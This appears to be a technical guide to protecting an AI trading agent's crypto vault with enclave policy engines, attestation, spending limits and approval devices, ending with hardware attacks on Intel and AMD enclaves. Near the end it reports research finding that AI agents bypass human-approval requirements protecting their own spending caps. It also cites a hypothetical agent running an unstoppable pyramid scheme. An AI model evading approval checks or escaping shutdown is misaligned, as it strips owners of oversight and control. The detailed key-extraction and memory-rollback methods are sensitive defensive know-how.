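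Turnkey expects lowercase addresses in rules for EIP-712 messages but mixed-case addresses in rules for EIP-7702 authorizations. In an EIP-7702 rule, an address with the wrong capitalization never matches, so a rule meant to deny that address has no effect.

Privy's *Stateful policies* describes a different risk, which is that the engine adds zero to its running total when it cannot read the amount in a request. If an owner tracks only a token's transfer function, approvals would add nothing to the total, whatever their size.

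To prevent this, the engine should refuse any request it cannot fully interpret. For the vault, this means permitting only one function of one contract, using the interface from that contract's source code. Before funding the vault, the owner should test the engine with requests it ought to refuse, including, for each argument, a request in which only that argument is wrong. The guard contract is a second safeguard because it reads the arguments with separate code, so a parsing error in the enclave does not affect it.

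### Prices and blockchain data from the host

A policy engine that compares prices or simulates trades needs outside data, and an enclave receives all of its data through the host. Suppose an engine limits each sale to $10,000, the vault's entire holdings are 80 WETH, and the host reports that WETH costs $25 instead of $2,500. The engine then values the 80 WETH at $2,000 and approves selling them all at once.

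A missing price can be as harmful as a false one. Cobo, another wallet company, says that if its price feed is unavailable for a token, its engine skips the dollar limit and lets the operation proceed. Anyone who could interrupt the feed could then remove the limit. Owners can also set a limit in units of the token, which needs no price. The vault's contract, by contrast, rejects a trade when the reference price is out of date.

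The enclave can fetch data from a website over an encrypted connection that it sets up itself. The host carrying the messages can block them but cannot read or alter them. Turnkey's TLS Fetcher enclave works this way and signs each response together with its arrival time. Turnkey uses it to fetch login settings, but the method would also work for prices. Because the website's data could still be wrong, an engine should compare at least two sources and refuse to sign if they disagree or one is missing.

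For blockchain data, the enclave can run a light client, a program that verifies the blockchain without storing all of it. An Ethereum light client starts from a block it already trusts. It then accepts a new block header, a short summary of the block, only if enough members of a committee of validators have signed it. The enclave can use each header to verify a single hash that covers every account and contract. When the host supplies a balance, it must also supply the other hashes the enclave needs to recompute that hash. If the balance is false, the recomputed hash won't match.

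*PASS* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a research design for shared wallets, puts a light client called Helios inside an Intel TDX enclave for this purpose. For the vault, a light client could verify the token balances and the reference price that the contract uses, because both are on the blockchain. It could also supply verified data for a simulation, which would remove the problem of a dishonest data provider but not the problem of state drift.

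A light client can't force the host to deliver the newest block, so a host that withholds blocks can leave the enclave with an outdated price. The engine should check the time of the latest verified block and stop signing if that block is too old. It must get the current time from a source other than the host. Turnkey's enclaves get it from Amazon's Nitro hardware.

### Counters that the host can roll back

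A policy engine that limits daily spending has to track how much the agent has already spent. To keep that total across restarts, the engine has to save it through the host.

Encrypting and signing the total is not enough. Suppose the engine enforces the $40,000 daily limit by itself, without the contract. In the morning it saves a total of zero, and the host keeps a copy. The agent trades $40,000, and the engine saves the new total. The host then restarts the enclave and supplies the morning's copy, which has a valid signature because the enclave really did create it. The agent can now trade another $40,000, and after four such restarts it will have traded $200,000 in a day. (An attacker who can tamper with the hardware may also be able to replay encrypted memory while the enclave is running.)

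One remedy is a counter that can only increase, kept where the host cannot reset it. Each time the engine saves its data, it increments the counter and stores the new value with the data. After a restart, it rejects data whose stored value is lower than the counter's. dstack, the open-source software that PASS uses on Intel TDX, includes such counters.

Turnkey uses time limits to protect its account data, where a rollback could bring back a deleted user or an old rule. The Notarizer's signature includes the time and expires after a fixed period, so the host cannot use a very old copy, but it can still use a recent one until the signature expires. The Notarizer also renews signatures on unchanged data, and the whitepaper describes it as checking only that the previous signature is still valid. If there is no further check, a host could keep an outdated copy valid by renewing its signature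 repeatedly. An owner who needs to remove a stolen API key quickly should ask Turnkey how it prevents this.

The simplest solution for the vault is to keep the total on the blockchain, as its contract already does, because no single host can restore an old version there. An enclave with a light client can read this total before signing a trade, but it must add any trades it has already signed that have not yet settled.

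Totals can also fail when the host is honest. Privy's rolling totals cover periods from one hour to 72 hours, but the engine updates them only after it signs. Suppose a thief sends twenty requests for $10,000 each at once, when nothing has counted toward a $40,000 limit. The engine may check every request against a total of zero and sign them all, approving $200,000. Privy warns of this and says these limits are meant for "disaster prevention" rather than strict enforcement. It recommends lower per-transaction limits and a limit on how quickly an application can send requests.

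AESP checks the budget and reserves the amount in one step, so two requests cannot spend the same money. It releases the reservation only if signing fails. Once a signed transaction has left the engine, the amount stays counted against the budget, because the agent could submit the transaction at any time.

### PASS and Liquefaction

PASS, published in April 2026, replaces most written rules with a ledger. One plain account on the blockchain holds everyone's money, and an enclave holds the account's key. The ledger, also inside the enclave, divides the money among subaccounts, each of which can spend only money that the ledger can trace to a deposit.

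If the vault's owner used PASS, he would deposit his $200,000 and claim it for his own subaccount. He might then transfer $10,000 to the agent's subaccount. The transfer changes only the ledger, so it has no fee and outsiders cannot see it. When the agent requests a payment, the enclave deducts the amount from the agent's subaccount and puts the payment in a queue. The enclave then signs the transaction and sends it to the network, so the agent never receives a signed transaction that it could hold back and submit later.

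Yu and colleagues wrote a mathematical model of PASS and proved several properties in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The most important for an owner is that subaccounts cannot create money. If L(u, a) is the amount of asset *a* in subaccount *u*, and D(a) is everything deposited minus everything withdrawn, then

Σᵤ L(u, a) ≤ D(a)

after any sequence of operations. Deposits do not raise the left side until someone claims them, and a claim only assigns money that has already arrived. Internal transfers leave the sum unchanged, and withdrawals reduce both sides.

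The proof covers the model, not the program that runs in the enclave. It also assumes that deposits are real. If the host could fake a deposit, the ledger would credit an account with money that does not exist, and the account holder could withdraw someone else's money. The light client is meant to prevent this.

PASS limits the amount a trading agent puts at risk but not the price of its trades. An agent with $10,000 in its subaccount could lose all of it in one bad swap, whereas the vault's contract would limit the loss to $100. Approvals and permits could put even more at risk, because a token contract doesn't distinguish between subaccounts of the one shared account. An unlimited approval made for the agent would expose the owner's $190,000 as well. The paper's design lets operators add conditions to the ledger's basic rule, and they would need one for approvals.

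The researchers tested PASS on AWS Nitro Enclaves and Intel TDX, where it handled about 33,000 and 71,000 internal transfers a second, respectively. These tests did not involve the blockchain, so they do not show how fast an agent could trade. The Nitro version stores its ledger outside the enclave, which the researchers concede may make it harder for users to reach their money. A host that restored an old ledger might also let the agent spend the same $10,000 twice, with the second $10,000 coming from the owner's share. Two of the four researchers work for Phala Network, which develops dstack, the software that runs the TDX version.

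Liquefaction, an earlier design that Austgen, Fábrega and colleagues published in 2024, also keeps an account's key in an enclave and attaches rules to its use. Because the key never leaves the enclave, the rules bind even the account's owner. The rules form a tree, so someone who receives part of the signing rights can be subject to further rules. PASS has simpler rules and, unlike Liquefaction, does not depend on contracts on Oasis, a blockchain designed for private data.

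Yu and colleagues report that Liquefaction can take up to 1,036.9 seconds, more than 17 minutes, to confirm an operation with finality because it waits for information from another blockchain. They report that internal operations in PASS take less than a millisecond, but a PASS withdrawal also has to wait for the blockchain. If the vault's agent had to wait 17 minutes before each trade, most price checks would be out of date. The delay would matter much less for the owner's withdrawals. A host would also find it harder to roll back records kept on a blockchain than a file on its own disk.

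## Verifying the enclave and controlling changes to its code and rules

An owner who uses a company's policy engine depends on code he did not write, on a machine he cannot see. Before he registers the enclave's key as his agent's session key, he should make five checks in this order:

1. Rebuild the enclave's code from its source.
2. Compare the resulting hash with the attested measurement.
3. Verify the manufacturer's signature and the age of the attestation.
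4. Confirm that the attested enclave produced the signing key.
5. Check which rules the policy engine has loaded.

Turnkey provides two kinds of evidence, boot proofs and app proofs. A boot proof combines Amazon's signed attestation with a manifest, a file that lists the program and settings approved for the enclave. An app proof is a statement about one result, such as a decision to allow a trade. The enclave signs this statement with a key that it creates at startup and never releases.

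### Rebuilding the code and comparing hashes

Compiling the same source code on two computers usually produces two different files, because the result can depend on the clock, the folder name or the number of processor cores. An owner whose hash doesn't match can't tell whether the mismatch comes from a harmless difference in build conditions or from a back door. A reproducible build removes the effect of these conditions, so everyone who compiles the same source gets an identical file. Turnkey's *Verifiable Foundations* (2025) describes StageX, the Linux distribution Turnkey uses for this purpose. StageX builds its compilers up from a 190-byte program that a person can check by hand, because a compromised compiler could add a back door to clean source code.

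Turnkey's enclaves have two layers of software, and the owner has to check both. The lower layer is QuorumOS, a small open-source operating system. Turnkey's *QuorumOS* gives the command that builds the operating system and prints its measurements. The owner compares these with PCR0, PCR1 and PCR2 in the attestation. Another value, PCR3, identifies the role that Amazon's cloud has assigned to the host, which shows whether the enclave is running in Turnkey's own account.

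The upper layer is the policy engine, which doesn't affect PCR0 to PCR2 because QuorumOS loads it after startup. Instead, the attestation contains a hash of the manifest, and the manifest contains a hash of the policy engine. The owner hashes the manifest, confirms that the result matches the hash in the attestation, and then reads the policy engine's hash from the manifest.

Many owners will not be able to verify more than this on their own. Turnkey tells customers to compare the program's hash with a list that Turnkey publishes. A match shows that the enclave is running the version Turnkey named, but not what that version does. To learn what it does, the owner needs source code that compiles to a program with the same hash, and someone they trust has to read that code. Turnkey lists such source code among the four things an independent verifier needs.

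Verification software may also skip comparing the measurements and the program's hash with expected values. According to its documentation, the `verify` function in Turnkey's Rust library checks the app proof's signature, Amazon's signature, the manifest's hash, and that both proofs name the same key. The listed steps do not include the comparison, so an attacker could run his own program in a genuine Nitro enclave and produce proofs that pass them all. Turnkey's *Proofs and Verification* puts the comparison last, as a step for "full independent verification", but the vault's owner should treat it as compulsory.

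### Amazon's signature and the age of the proof

To verify the signature, the owner downloads Amazon's root certificate, which is valid until October 2049, and follows a chain of certificates from it to the key that signed the attestation. A valid chain shows that Amazon vouches for the enclave, but the owner still cannot inspect Amazon's hypervisor. On other hardware, a valid signature may also come from a thief who has extracted an attestation key.

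A boot proof is created when the enclave starts, which may be months before a request, and it does not show that the same enclave handled that request. An owner would normally rule out an old attestation by sending the enclave a random number to include in a new one, but Turnkey stated in January 2025 that QuorumOS did not use the attestation field for this number.

An app proof can serve the same purpose. Turnkey's proof of a policy decision includes the signatures on the request, and each request contains the current time. If the owner sends a new request and receives a proof containing that request's signature, the enclave must have signed the proof after he sent the request.

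### Connecting the proof to the session key

Valid boot proofs don't protect the vault if the owner registers the wrong key. A dishonest employee could show him proofs from a genuine enclave along with an address whose private key the employee holds. To prevent this, Turnkey's Signer enclave produces an app proof whenever it creates a wallet, containing the customer's account, the wallet and the new blockchain address. The owner verifies the proof and compares its address with the one he is about to register in the vault's contract.

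The enclave signs this proof with its startup key rather than the Quorum Key, a long-lived key shared by all enclaves that run the same application. Turnkey explains that the Quorum Key passes from one version of the software to the next, so its signature would not show which version produced a result.

The proof shows how the address was created, but not that the private key has stayed inside the enclave since. Turnkey's policy language includes an export action, and later versions of the Signer will also be able to use the key. The owner can add a rule that denies exports, but their root users can override it.

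### Which rules the engine has loaded

The Policy Engine's hash doesn't cover the rules, so the owner has to check them separately. The app proof for a policy decision gives some evidence about them, because it contains the outcome and a hash of the customer's account data, which includes the users, the root quorum and the policies. But the hash doesn't reveal the rules. To confirm them, the owner needs the exact data and Turnkey's hashing method to compute the hash himself.

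He can still use the hash to detect unexpected changes. He records the new value after each deliberate change to his account and investigates if a later proof contains a different one. The cause may be harmless, such as a new wallet label, or someone may have deleted the $10,000 limit. He should also occasionally send a forbidden request to check that the engine refuses it.

App proofs show that the engine made certain decisions, but not that nobody used the key in some other way. The vault's owner can check for other uses by comparing the blockchain, which records every trade, with the requests Turnkey received. If a trade has no matching request, someone is probably using a copy of the session key.

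### Releasing a key only to attested code

An owner who runs his own policy engine in a Nitro enclave can seal the session key with the help of Amazon's Key Management Service (KMS). Trail of Bits' *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves*, published by a security firm in August 2026, explains how this works and how it can fail. For the vault, the process would have four steps:

1. The enclave creates a temporary key pair and obtains an attestation containing the public key.
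2. It sends KMS the attestation and an encrypted data key, which it needs to unlock the session key.
3. KMS checks that the attestation is genuine and at most five minutes old, and that its measurement matches the policy set for the KMS key.
4. KMS decrypts the data key and encrypts it again with the enclave's public key, so the host cannot read it on the way back.

The attestation is not cryptographically tied to the rest of the KMS request, so for five minutes a malicious host can attach it to its own requests. The host cannot read the replies, but it can confuse the enclave by passing them on. The host might also make the enclave use an unprotected KMS key. Trail of Bits recommends that the enclave open its own encrypted connection to KMS, and that its measured code include the full identifier of the correct key.

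A careless key policy can undo these protections. In one example from Trail of Bits, one policy entry requires the correct enclave measurement, but another gives the whole AWS account full access to the key, so any role in that account with suitable permissions can use it without an enclave. Staff at a company that runs the policy engine for customers could use the key this way while the enclave still passed every attestation check.

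The company could prevent this by locking a correct policy so that no one, including itself, can change it. But fixing a bug in the engine would then be very hard, because the corrected version would have a different measurement and could not get the key. The policy could instead accept any code signed with the developer's certificate, but then whoever controls the certificate's private key can authorize new code. Even if the policy is locked, AWS support can restore the default one. Trail of Bits knows of no public log in which customers would see such a change.

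The vault's owner can avoid most of this problem because he can replace his session key without losing any money. He can restrict the key to one version of the engine and let the next version create a new key, which he registers in the vault's contract. The owner of a plain account can't do this, because if he loses its key, he loses the money.

Turnkey relies on people to release its keys. It splits the Quorum Key into shares, and any sufficiently large subset, such as three out of five, can restore it. Each shareholder checks a new enclave's attestation and manifest, then encrypts their share so that only this enclave can read it. Before this, members of a second group rebuild the program themselves and sign their approval of the manifest on a computer that is never online.

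Because cloud machines can disappear at night, a running enclave can also pass the Quorum Key to a new enclave after checking the new enclave's attestation and approvals. A new version of a program can therefore seemingly receive the key without any action by the shareholders, once the second group has approved it, so customers depend on that group. Customers can detect code changes by regularly fetching the latest boot proof, but only after Turnkey has started running the new code.

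### Attestation checked by a contract

The vault's owner checks the attestation himself and then registers the enclave's key. A contract could make the check instead. *Secure Autonomous Agent Payments* (Acharya, 2025) proposes a design called TIVA, in which a wallet contract pays only if the user has authorized the payment. The user can sign a mandate in advance or store general limits in the contract. A mandate might allow the purchase of up to three units of a product at $100 each from one seller before a certain date. The contract can also require a valid enclave attestation with each transaction, or accept transactions only from enclave keys on a list.

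The list is more practical. A developer from the company Sparsity reports in the forum thread *ERC-8004* that verifying an attestation on the blockchain can easily exceed the gas limit, the most computation the network permits. With the list, someone has to verify each enclave only once, and the contract then checks ordinary signatures.

A thief who steals the agent's key may well find the user's signed credential with it, because the agent has to present the credential. Acharya's argument that the stolen key gives no authority without the credential is therefore too optimistic. If the contract applies general limits, the thief can spend up to those limits without a new signature from the user. Acharya's security analysis is qualitative, and he leaves building a prototype to future work.

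ERC-8004, an Ethereum standard for finding agents and judging whether to trust them, includes a registry for the results of such checks. The first draft (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) described a contract that would verify an enclave's proof on the blockchain and record the result. In the later text, the agent's owner names a validator and links to the evidence, and the validator posts a score from 0 to 100. Ethereum's *ERC-8004* leaves payments out of its scope and sets no spending limits, though some accounts say it does.

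A score is only as reliable as the validator who gave it, because the owner of a dishonest agent could name his own address as the validator and give the agent a score of 100. A contract that uses the registry should therefore accept scores only from validators that the contract's owner has chosen, and should check the date of each score. Validators can post a new score for the same request, which lets them withdraw approval if they discover a flaw in the enclave's code. But the registry only stores scores, so someone still has to write the wallet rule that acts on them.

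Neither design proves which private rules an engine applied. *ERC-8354* (Fatonie, Firdani and Muhammad, 2026), a draft standard from July, proposes using a zero-knowledge proof for this. The policy engine proves, without revealing the policy, that it checked a particular action against a previously registered policy and allowed the action. A guard contract verifies the proof before the action runs.

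The proposal's forum thread, *ERC-8354* (2026), acknowledges that the proof shows only that the registered program ran. A program that ignored its rules and allowed everything would produce equally valid proofs, so somebody has to examine the code, as with an attested enclave.

### Connections that end at another machine

An owner may check an enclave's attestation while opening an encrypted connection to send it secrets. The owner then needs a guarantee that the attestation comes from the machine at the other end. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (*Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, 2026) found that a common design doesn't provide this guarantee.

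In this design, the enclave sends its attestation during the handshake, the opening exchange in which the two sides agree on encryption keys. The researchers used ProVerif, a tool that checks security protocols mathematically, to analyse seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection. None guaranteed that the data would go to the machine described in the attestation. A user could verify a genuine enclave running the right code and still send his secrets to a different machine. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) explains that he might not notice, because the genuine service can still carry out his request.

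The attestation lacks a secret known only to the two ends of that connection. Sardar and colleagues recommend sending the attestation after the handshake instead. They first reported the flaw in October 2025, and it later received a severity rating of 7.5 out of 10. By September 2026, the company Privasys had made this change, but the researchers considered Edgeless Systems' Contrast and Meta's AI system still vulnerable.

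SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) calls these diversion attacks, but diversion is a separate problem in which the connection reaches another enclave running identical code. *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes countering both by proving which organization runs the machine. It argues that an attacker would need a key from inside the enclave and could get it only by physically attacking the machine, which a trustworthy organization would prevent.

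Sardar and colleagues give a reason to doubt this. An enclave's software can also create a predictable key if its random numbers are poor, and knowing who guards the building would not help with that. Some AMD processors have had a fault that could return poor random numbers without reporting an error.

How much this matters to the vault's owner depends on what he sends. A trade request will soon be public anyway, although an attacker who sees it early could trade ahead of it. A private key would be permanently compromised, so he should let the enclave create the session key instead of importing one. Turnkey's app proofs are less exposed to this problem because each is a signature on a particular result and remains valid evidence of that result whichever machine delivers it.

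### Who may change the rules

These checks verify the enclave only at one moment, and an administrator could change the rules to remove every limit a minute later. *Manage policies*, a guide for users of the crypto company Ripple's policy engine, warns that an update can also change who may make the next one. In the guide's example, a change needs approval from two policy operators and two compliance staff.

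On Turnkey, the root users have this power, and no policy can give anyone else the right to perform root-quorum actions. A new account has only one root user, so before funding the vault, its owner should add two more and require approval from any two of the three. If he works alone, he can keep the three keys on separate devices in different places. A thief would then need two of them, and the owner could lose one without losing control.

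The vault's contract should apply a lower limit immediately, but delay any change that raises a limit, adds an exchange or replaces the price source. Suppose someone steals the administrator's key and proposes to weaken the price check from 99% to zero. A 48-hour delay gives an owner who receives an alert time to cancel the change or withdraw his money. An owner who gets no alerts and checks the vault only once a week needs a delay of more than a week. The old limits still apply during the delay, so a hijacked agent can lose at most the usual $400 a day.

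This works only if the administrator's key cannot also withdraw the money or control the address that receives withdrawals. Otherwise the thief could take the money without changing any rules. Changes to the withdrawal address need the same delay.

### Revocation and the emergency stop

If the session key leaks, the owner should first revoke it in the vault's contract. This disables every copy of the key and blocks trades that the enclave has signed but the agent has not yet submitted. Deleting the agent's API key at Turnkey stops new requests there, but doesn't stop a thief who has a copy of the session key.

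The revocation takes effect only when the network includes it in a block. A thief who sees it in the public pool could pay a higher fee to get another trade in first. Since the contract's limits still apply, he could take at most what remains of that day's $400.

The owner may also want to stop the agent before knowing what has gone wrong. The contract can have a separate key that can only pause trading. One person should be able to use it alone, because a thief could use it to stop the vault's trading but not to take money. Resuming trading should require the full quorum.

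Ripple suggests narrow permissions and a high quorum for emergency rules. That is sensible for powers like moving all the money to a new wallet, but a pause that needs several people's approval may come too late if they are asleep.

A pause should never block withdrawals. It also leaves holdings unsold, so an owner who no longer wants WETH has to withdraw and sell it himself.

### Keeping approvals out of the agent's reach

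None of these controls works if the agent can approve its own requests. In *I-HITL* (October 2026), Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues found that agents built on many frontier models can bypass human-approval requirements, including those that protect their own spending caps. The vault's owner should therefore never approve a change through an account or device that the agent can use.

Breckenridge and colleagues also define two conditions for a secure approval system. It must accept an approval that an honest person gives, and an attacker must never be able to make it accept one that nobody gave. They prove that no system can meet both conditions if the owner's only connection to the service runs through a computer the agent controls, so the owner needs a trusted device outside the agent's reach.

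A separate device must also prove to the service that it created its own approval key. Otherwise, a compromised computer could register a different key during setup. The researchers say that authenticator apps and hardware wallets generally don't meet their requirements. Their prototype, Countersign, uses a phone or a Ledger hardware wallet with additional software, and the owner approves each action with a button or a biometric check.

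Ledger, which makes hardware wallets, offers a separate signing device to protect agents. SC Media's *Ledger launches open-source toolkit for secure AI agents* (2026) describes the Ledger Agent Stack, released in July. An agent can read balances and draft transactions by itself, but a person must confirm sensitive actions on the device. An attacker who takes over the agent's computer can therefore prepare a theft but cannot complete it alone.

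The owner must still understand what he is confirming, which Bybit's signers did not. Confirming every trade would also defeat much of the purpose of an autonomous agent. With a $40,000 daily total and a $1,000 minimum trade, he might have to press the button 40 times a day, and he would probably stop reading the screen. He would do better to use the session key for swaps within the limits and the device for withdrawals, rule changes and resuming after a pause.

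### Code that nobody can stop

Rules that keep administrators from interfering can also keep them from stopping a harmful agent. The position paper *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (Marino and Juels, 2025) describes a hypothetical agent that is told to increase its cryptocurrency holdings and decides to launch a pyramid scheme. The agent writes the scheme as a smart contract, which nobody can alter, and the payments don't pass through a bank that could freeze them. If the agent itself runs on a decentralized network of enclaves, nobody can shut it down either, since the isolation meant to protect agents from dishonest hosts would also keep the police out.

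Marino and Juels call for kill switches in agents and in the contracts they use, and for testing agents before they get access to a blockchain. Their scenario is hypothetical, and they overstate how permanent contracts are, since an administrator can often replace the code behind a proxy. They do accept that authorities can sometimes intervene where people exchange cryptocurrency for ordinary money.

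The argument applies best to systems designed to have no administrator, so that users don't have to trust one. A locked KMS policy is a small example, because it blocks engineers who want to fix a bug as well as dishonest employees.

A vault contract can make its trading limits permanent and still let the owner revoke the agent's session key and withdraw his money at any time. The session key also expires at the end of the month, and the agent can't trade after that unless the owner registers a new one. The expiry stops the agent even if the owner has died or lost his keys, but the money will then stay in the contract forever unless he has given a second person a way to withdraw it.

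## What an attacker gains by breaking the enclave hardware

An owner who verifies an enclave relies on its hardware for three guarantees: outsiders cannot read the enclave's memory (secrecy), they cannot change that memory or restore an older version of it (integrity and freshness), and the attestation describes the code that is running. Since October 2025, researchers have broken all three on Intel and AMD servers.

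The damage depends on which guarantee fails. An attacker who can read the policy engine's memory can copy the signing key and use it where no rules apply. An attacker who can restore old memory might undo a new rule or reset a spending total. One who can forge attestations can persuade an owner to trust an unprotected machine. These consequences are mostly inferences, because none of the researchers reported attacking a policy engine that signs trades for an AI agent, though some attacked similar systems.

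Most of the attacks use an interposer, a small circuit board placed between a memory module and its slot. DDR4 and DDR5 are successive generations of memory module.

| Attack | Hardware | Access needed | Cost of parts | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | Intel SGX with DDR4 | Physical access to the server | Under $1,000 | Copied an attestation key |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 | Limited physical access | Under €50 | Read and changed protected memory on SGX |
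| TEE.fail (2025) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | Physical access and control of the host's software | Under $1,000 | Copied attestation and signing keys |
| DDRop (2026) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | One brief visit and control of the host's software | $159 | Kept old data in memory and forged a TDX measurement |
| MilanLaunchy and BadFuse (2026) | AMD SEV-SNP on EPYC Milan processors | Control of the host's software and firmware | None | Copied the secret behind the chip's attestation keys |

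### Copying a key from encrypted memory

Server enclaves encrypt their memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always gives the same ciphertext. If the policy engine keeps a yes-or-no setting in one block of memory, an observer who cannot decrypt the block sees only two ciphertexts there. Once he works out which one means yes, he can read the setting at any time. The same method works for any data with few possible values, because the observer can compile a dictionary of their ciphertexts.

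SGX on desktop processors did not have this weakness. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) explains that the change to deterministic encryption helped raise protected memory from 512 MB to 1 TB. The server versions also lost the earlier protection against tampering and replay.

WireTap exploits deterministic encryption on DDR4. Its passive interposer reads the traffic between the processor and the memory without altering it. Intel (2025) describes how the researchers built a dictionary for data that take few values. According to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*, they used second-hand electronics and extracted the key that signs SGX attestations.

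TEE.fail extends the method to DDR5. Chuang and colleagues tested it on fifth-generation Intel Xeon processors and AMD's Zen 5, and Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) also lists fourth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 as affected. The interposer can monitor only one memory channel, so the attacker also needs control of the operating system to place the targeted data on that channel.

The attack can recover a private key from one signature. Ethereum's plain accounts sign transactions with an algorithm called ECDSA, which combines the private key *d* with a secret number *k* that the signer chooses afresh each time. If *z* is the hash of the message, *n* a public constant and (*r*, *s*) the finished signature, then

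*s* = *k*⁻¹(*z* + *rd*) mod *n*.

Everyone can see *r*, *s* and *z*. Anyone who also learns *k* can therefore compute the private key:

*d* = *r*⁻¹(*sk* − *z*) mod *n*.

Signing software leaks *k* through the table it uses to speed up multiplying a curve point by *k*. It first stores small multiples of the point in the table, then works through *k* a few bits at a time, fetching the entry for each group of bits. With groups of four bits, the table has 16 entries and a 256-bit *k* takes 64 fetches. The attacker compares the ciphertext of each fetched entry with a dictionary of the 16 possibilities, learning four bits of *k* per fetch and all of *k* after 64.

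Programmers often write cryptographic code to run in constant time, so that its speed reveals nothing about the key, but this does not stop an attacker who can observe the data. Chuang and colleagues recovered an Intel attestation key from a single signing operation. They also extracted signing keys from the constant-time ECDSA code in OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library, while it ran in an AMD SEV-SNP virtual machine. The AMD processor had a newer feature that hides ciphertext from the hypervisor, but an interposer reads the ciphertext from the wires.

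The AMD experiment closely resembles an attack on a policy engine, which might sign Ethereum transactions with the same algorithm in the same kind of virtual machine. The attack might not work on a particular engine, because its software may handle *k* differently. If it worked, the attacker might need to watch only one ordinary trade to recover the key. He could then sign any transaction on his own computer without leaving anything unusual in the engine's records. The vault's contract would still limit him to permitted swaps, but if the owner kept another 50,000 USDC in a plain account with its key in the same enclave, the attacker could take all of it.

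An attacker gains more from a key that many machines share. Secret, a blockchain that uses SGX to keep contract data private, gives every validator's enclave the same master key. Chuang and colleagues extracted one node's private key directly from its enclave, which let them obtain the master key without forging an attestation. The network had a market value of $57 million. If a wallet company gave all its SGX enclaves one key for decrypting customers' wallets, one compromised machine could expose every customer. Turnkey's enclaves also share such keys, but they run on Nitro rather than SGX.

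### Keeping old data in memory

An attacker can tamper with encrypted memory without being able to read it. Asad and colleagues distinguish four ways a hostile hypervisor can do this: connecting one of the virtual machine's addresses to a different page of memory (remapping), putting back an old ciphertext (replay), making two addresses lead to the same page (aliasing), and writing random bytes (corruption). AMD's table of page owners is meant to stop a hypervisor from doing this by controlling which addresses software may use, but an interposer can change what happens after the processor has sent an address to the memory module.

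Battering RAM uses aliasing, in which two memory addresses lead to the same data. Its predecessor, BadRAM, created aliases by altering a memory module's stored description to show twice the real capacity. Wilke, whose dissertation covers BadRAM, reports that the attack produced forged attestation reports on SEV-SNP. Intel and AMD responded with software fixes, according to KU Leuven, the university behind both attacks. Startup checks can detect a module's overstated capacity, but the Battering RAM interposer behaves normally until the attacker flips a switch, then redirects protected addresses to locations the attacker controls.

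The Hacker News (2025) reports that this let the researchers corrupt or replay encrypted memory, and that it affects SGX and SEV-SNP systems with DDR4. Intel says the researchers could read and write protected memory at will on SGX. An attacker with that access to a policy engine could copy its key and change its rules while it was running. The measurement would not change, because the engine would not need to restart.

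DDR5's different command format makes this redirection impractical. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes another way to tamper with DDR5 memory. An interposer makes the memory module discard a write as faulty and hides the error from the processor. The old data stay in place and decrypt correctly because they are valid ciphertext for that address, and the processor cannot check whether they are current.

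The interposer runs at full memory speed and takes minutes to install. The $159 covers the parts for one system when parts are ordered for ten, and excludes labour and research. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) describes DDRop as the first attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system, whereas earlier attacks had only read data.

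On TDX, De Meulemeester and colleagues used dropped writes to take over a page table, which maps a virtual machine's addresses to physical memory. Intel's software clears each new page table by writing empty entries. The interposer dropped those writes, so the table kept entries that the attacker had prepared. In every attempt, those entries let the attacker's own virtual machine reach any address in the server's memory.

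If TDX was in its default mode, called logical integrity, the attacker could then corrupt the control data of another customer's virtual machine, which include a flag that permits debugging. Each virtual machine has its own encryption key, so the attacker's data became random bits when the processor decrypted them with the victim's key, and each attempt had a 50% chance of setting the flag. Once it was set, the host could copy the victim's memory in readable form and then restore the original control data. The victim's attestation status stayed the same throughout.

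TDX also has a stronger mode, cryptographic integrity, which prevents this tampering between virtual machines with different keys. This mode would protect a policy engine's memory against the demonstrated debug attack, so an owner who runs the engine on TDX should ask whether the host uses it. The mode does not prevent the forged attestation described below.

An attacker could also drop a write to cancel a change in the policy engine's own data. Suppose only the engine enforces the $40,000 daily limit, and the agent has traded $30,000. The agent trades another $10,000, and the engine updates the total to $40,000. If the interposer drops that update, the engine will read $30,000 again and approve another $10,000 trade. The attacker could repeat this until the agent had traded the whole vault. The attacker could also drop the write that changes a rule, so that a limit the owner had cut from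 $10,000 to $2,000 would stay at $10,000.

Nobody has demonstrated this attack on a policy engine. It would take some precision, because the attacker has to find the right place in memory and the processor may read the new total from its own cache for a while rather than from memory. But the usual remedy for storage rollback, a counter that the enclave checks after a restart, would not detect the attack because the enclave never restarts. The attack would not affect the daily total in the vault's contract.

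### Making unprotected code look genuine

To copy a key from the owner's policy engine, an attacker needs access to the machine that runs it. Forging attestations is easier because he can extract an attestation key from a server he owns and use it to deceive people with no connection to that server.

Intel's attestations for both SGX and TDX depend on one small Intel-signed enclave that certifies each machine's attestation keys. Chuang and colleagues extracted this enclave's key from a machine that Intel's system rated fully up to date. They could then use any computer to certify their own attestation keys and sign reports for any measurement. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, puts the time needed at about 15 minutes and adds that one forged TDX report passed at Intel's highest trust level even though its measurements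 were nonsensical.

A more careful forger would copy the real policy engine's measurement into the report, which would then pass all the owner's checks. The owner would register the session key that came with the report, and the attacker would already have the matching private key.

This too is an inference for a trading vault, but WireTap demonstrates a very similar attack. A machine with a forged attestation joined Secret's test network and received the secret seed that the network gives to trusted machines. The same could happen to any service that automatically releases a wallet key to whichever enclave presents the right measurement.

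Chuang and colleagues also attacked dstack, the software that the shared-wallet design PASS runs on when it uses TDX. They broke TDX's guarantees for all applications that rely on dstack. The two they tested, a tool for hosting programming notebooks and a front end for a language model, both passed attestation while running with no protection. They also presented an attestation from an NVIDIA graphics processor in a different computer as their own. A forged enclave would be especially costly for PASS's users, whose money is all in one plain account.

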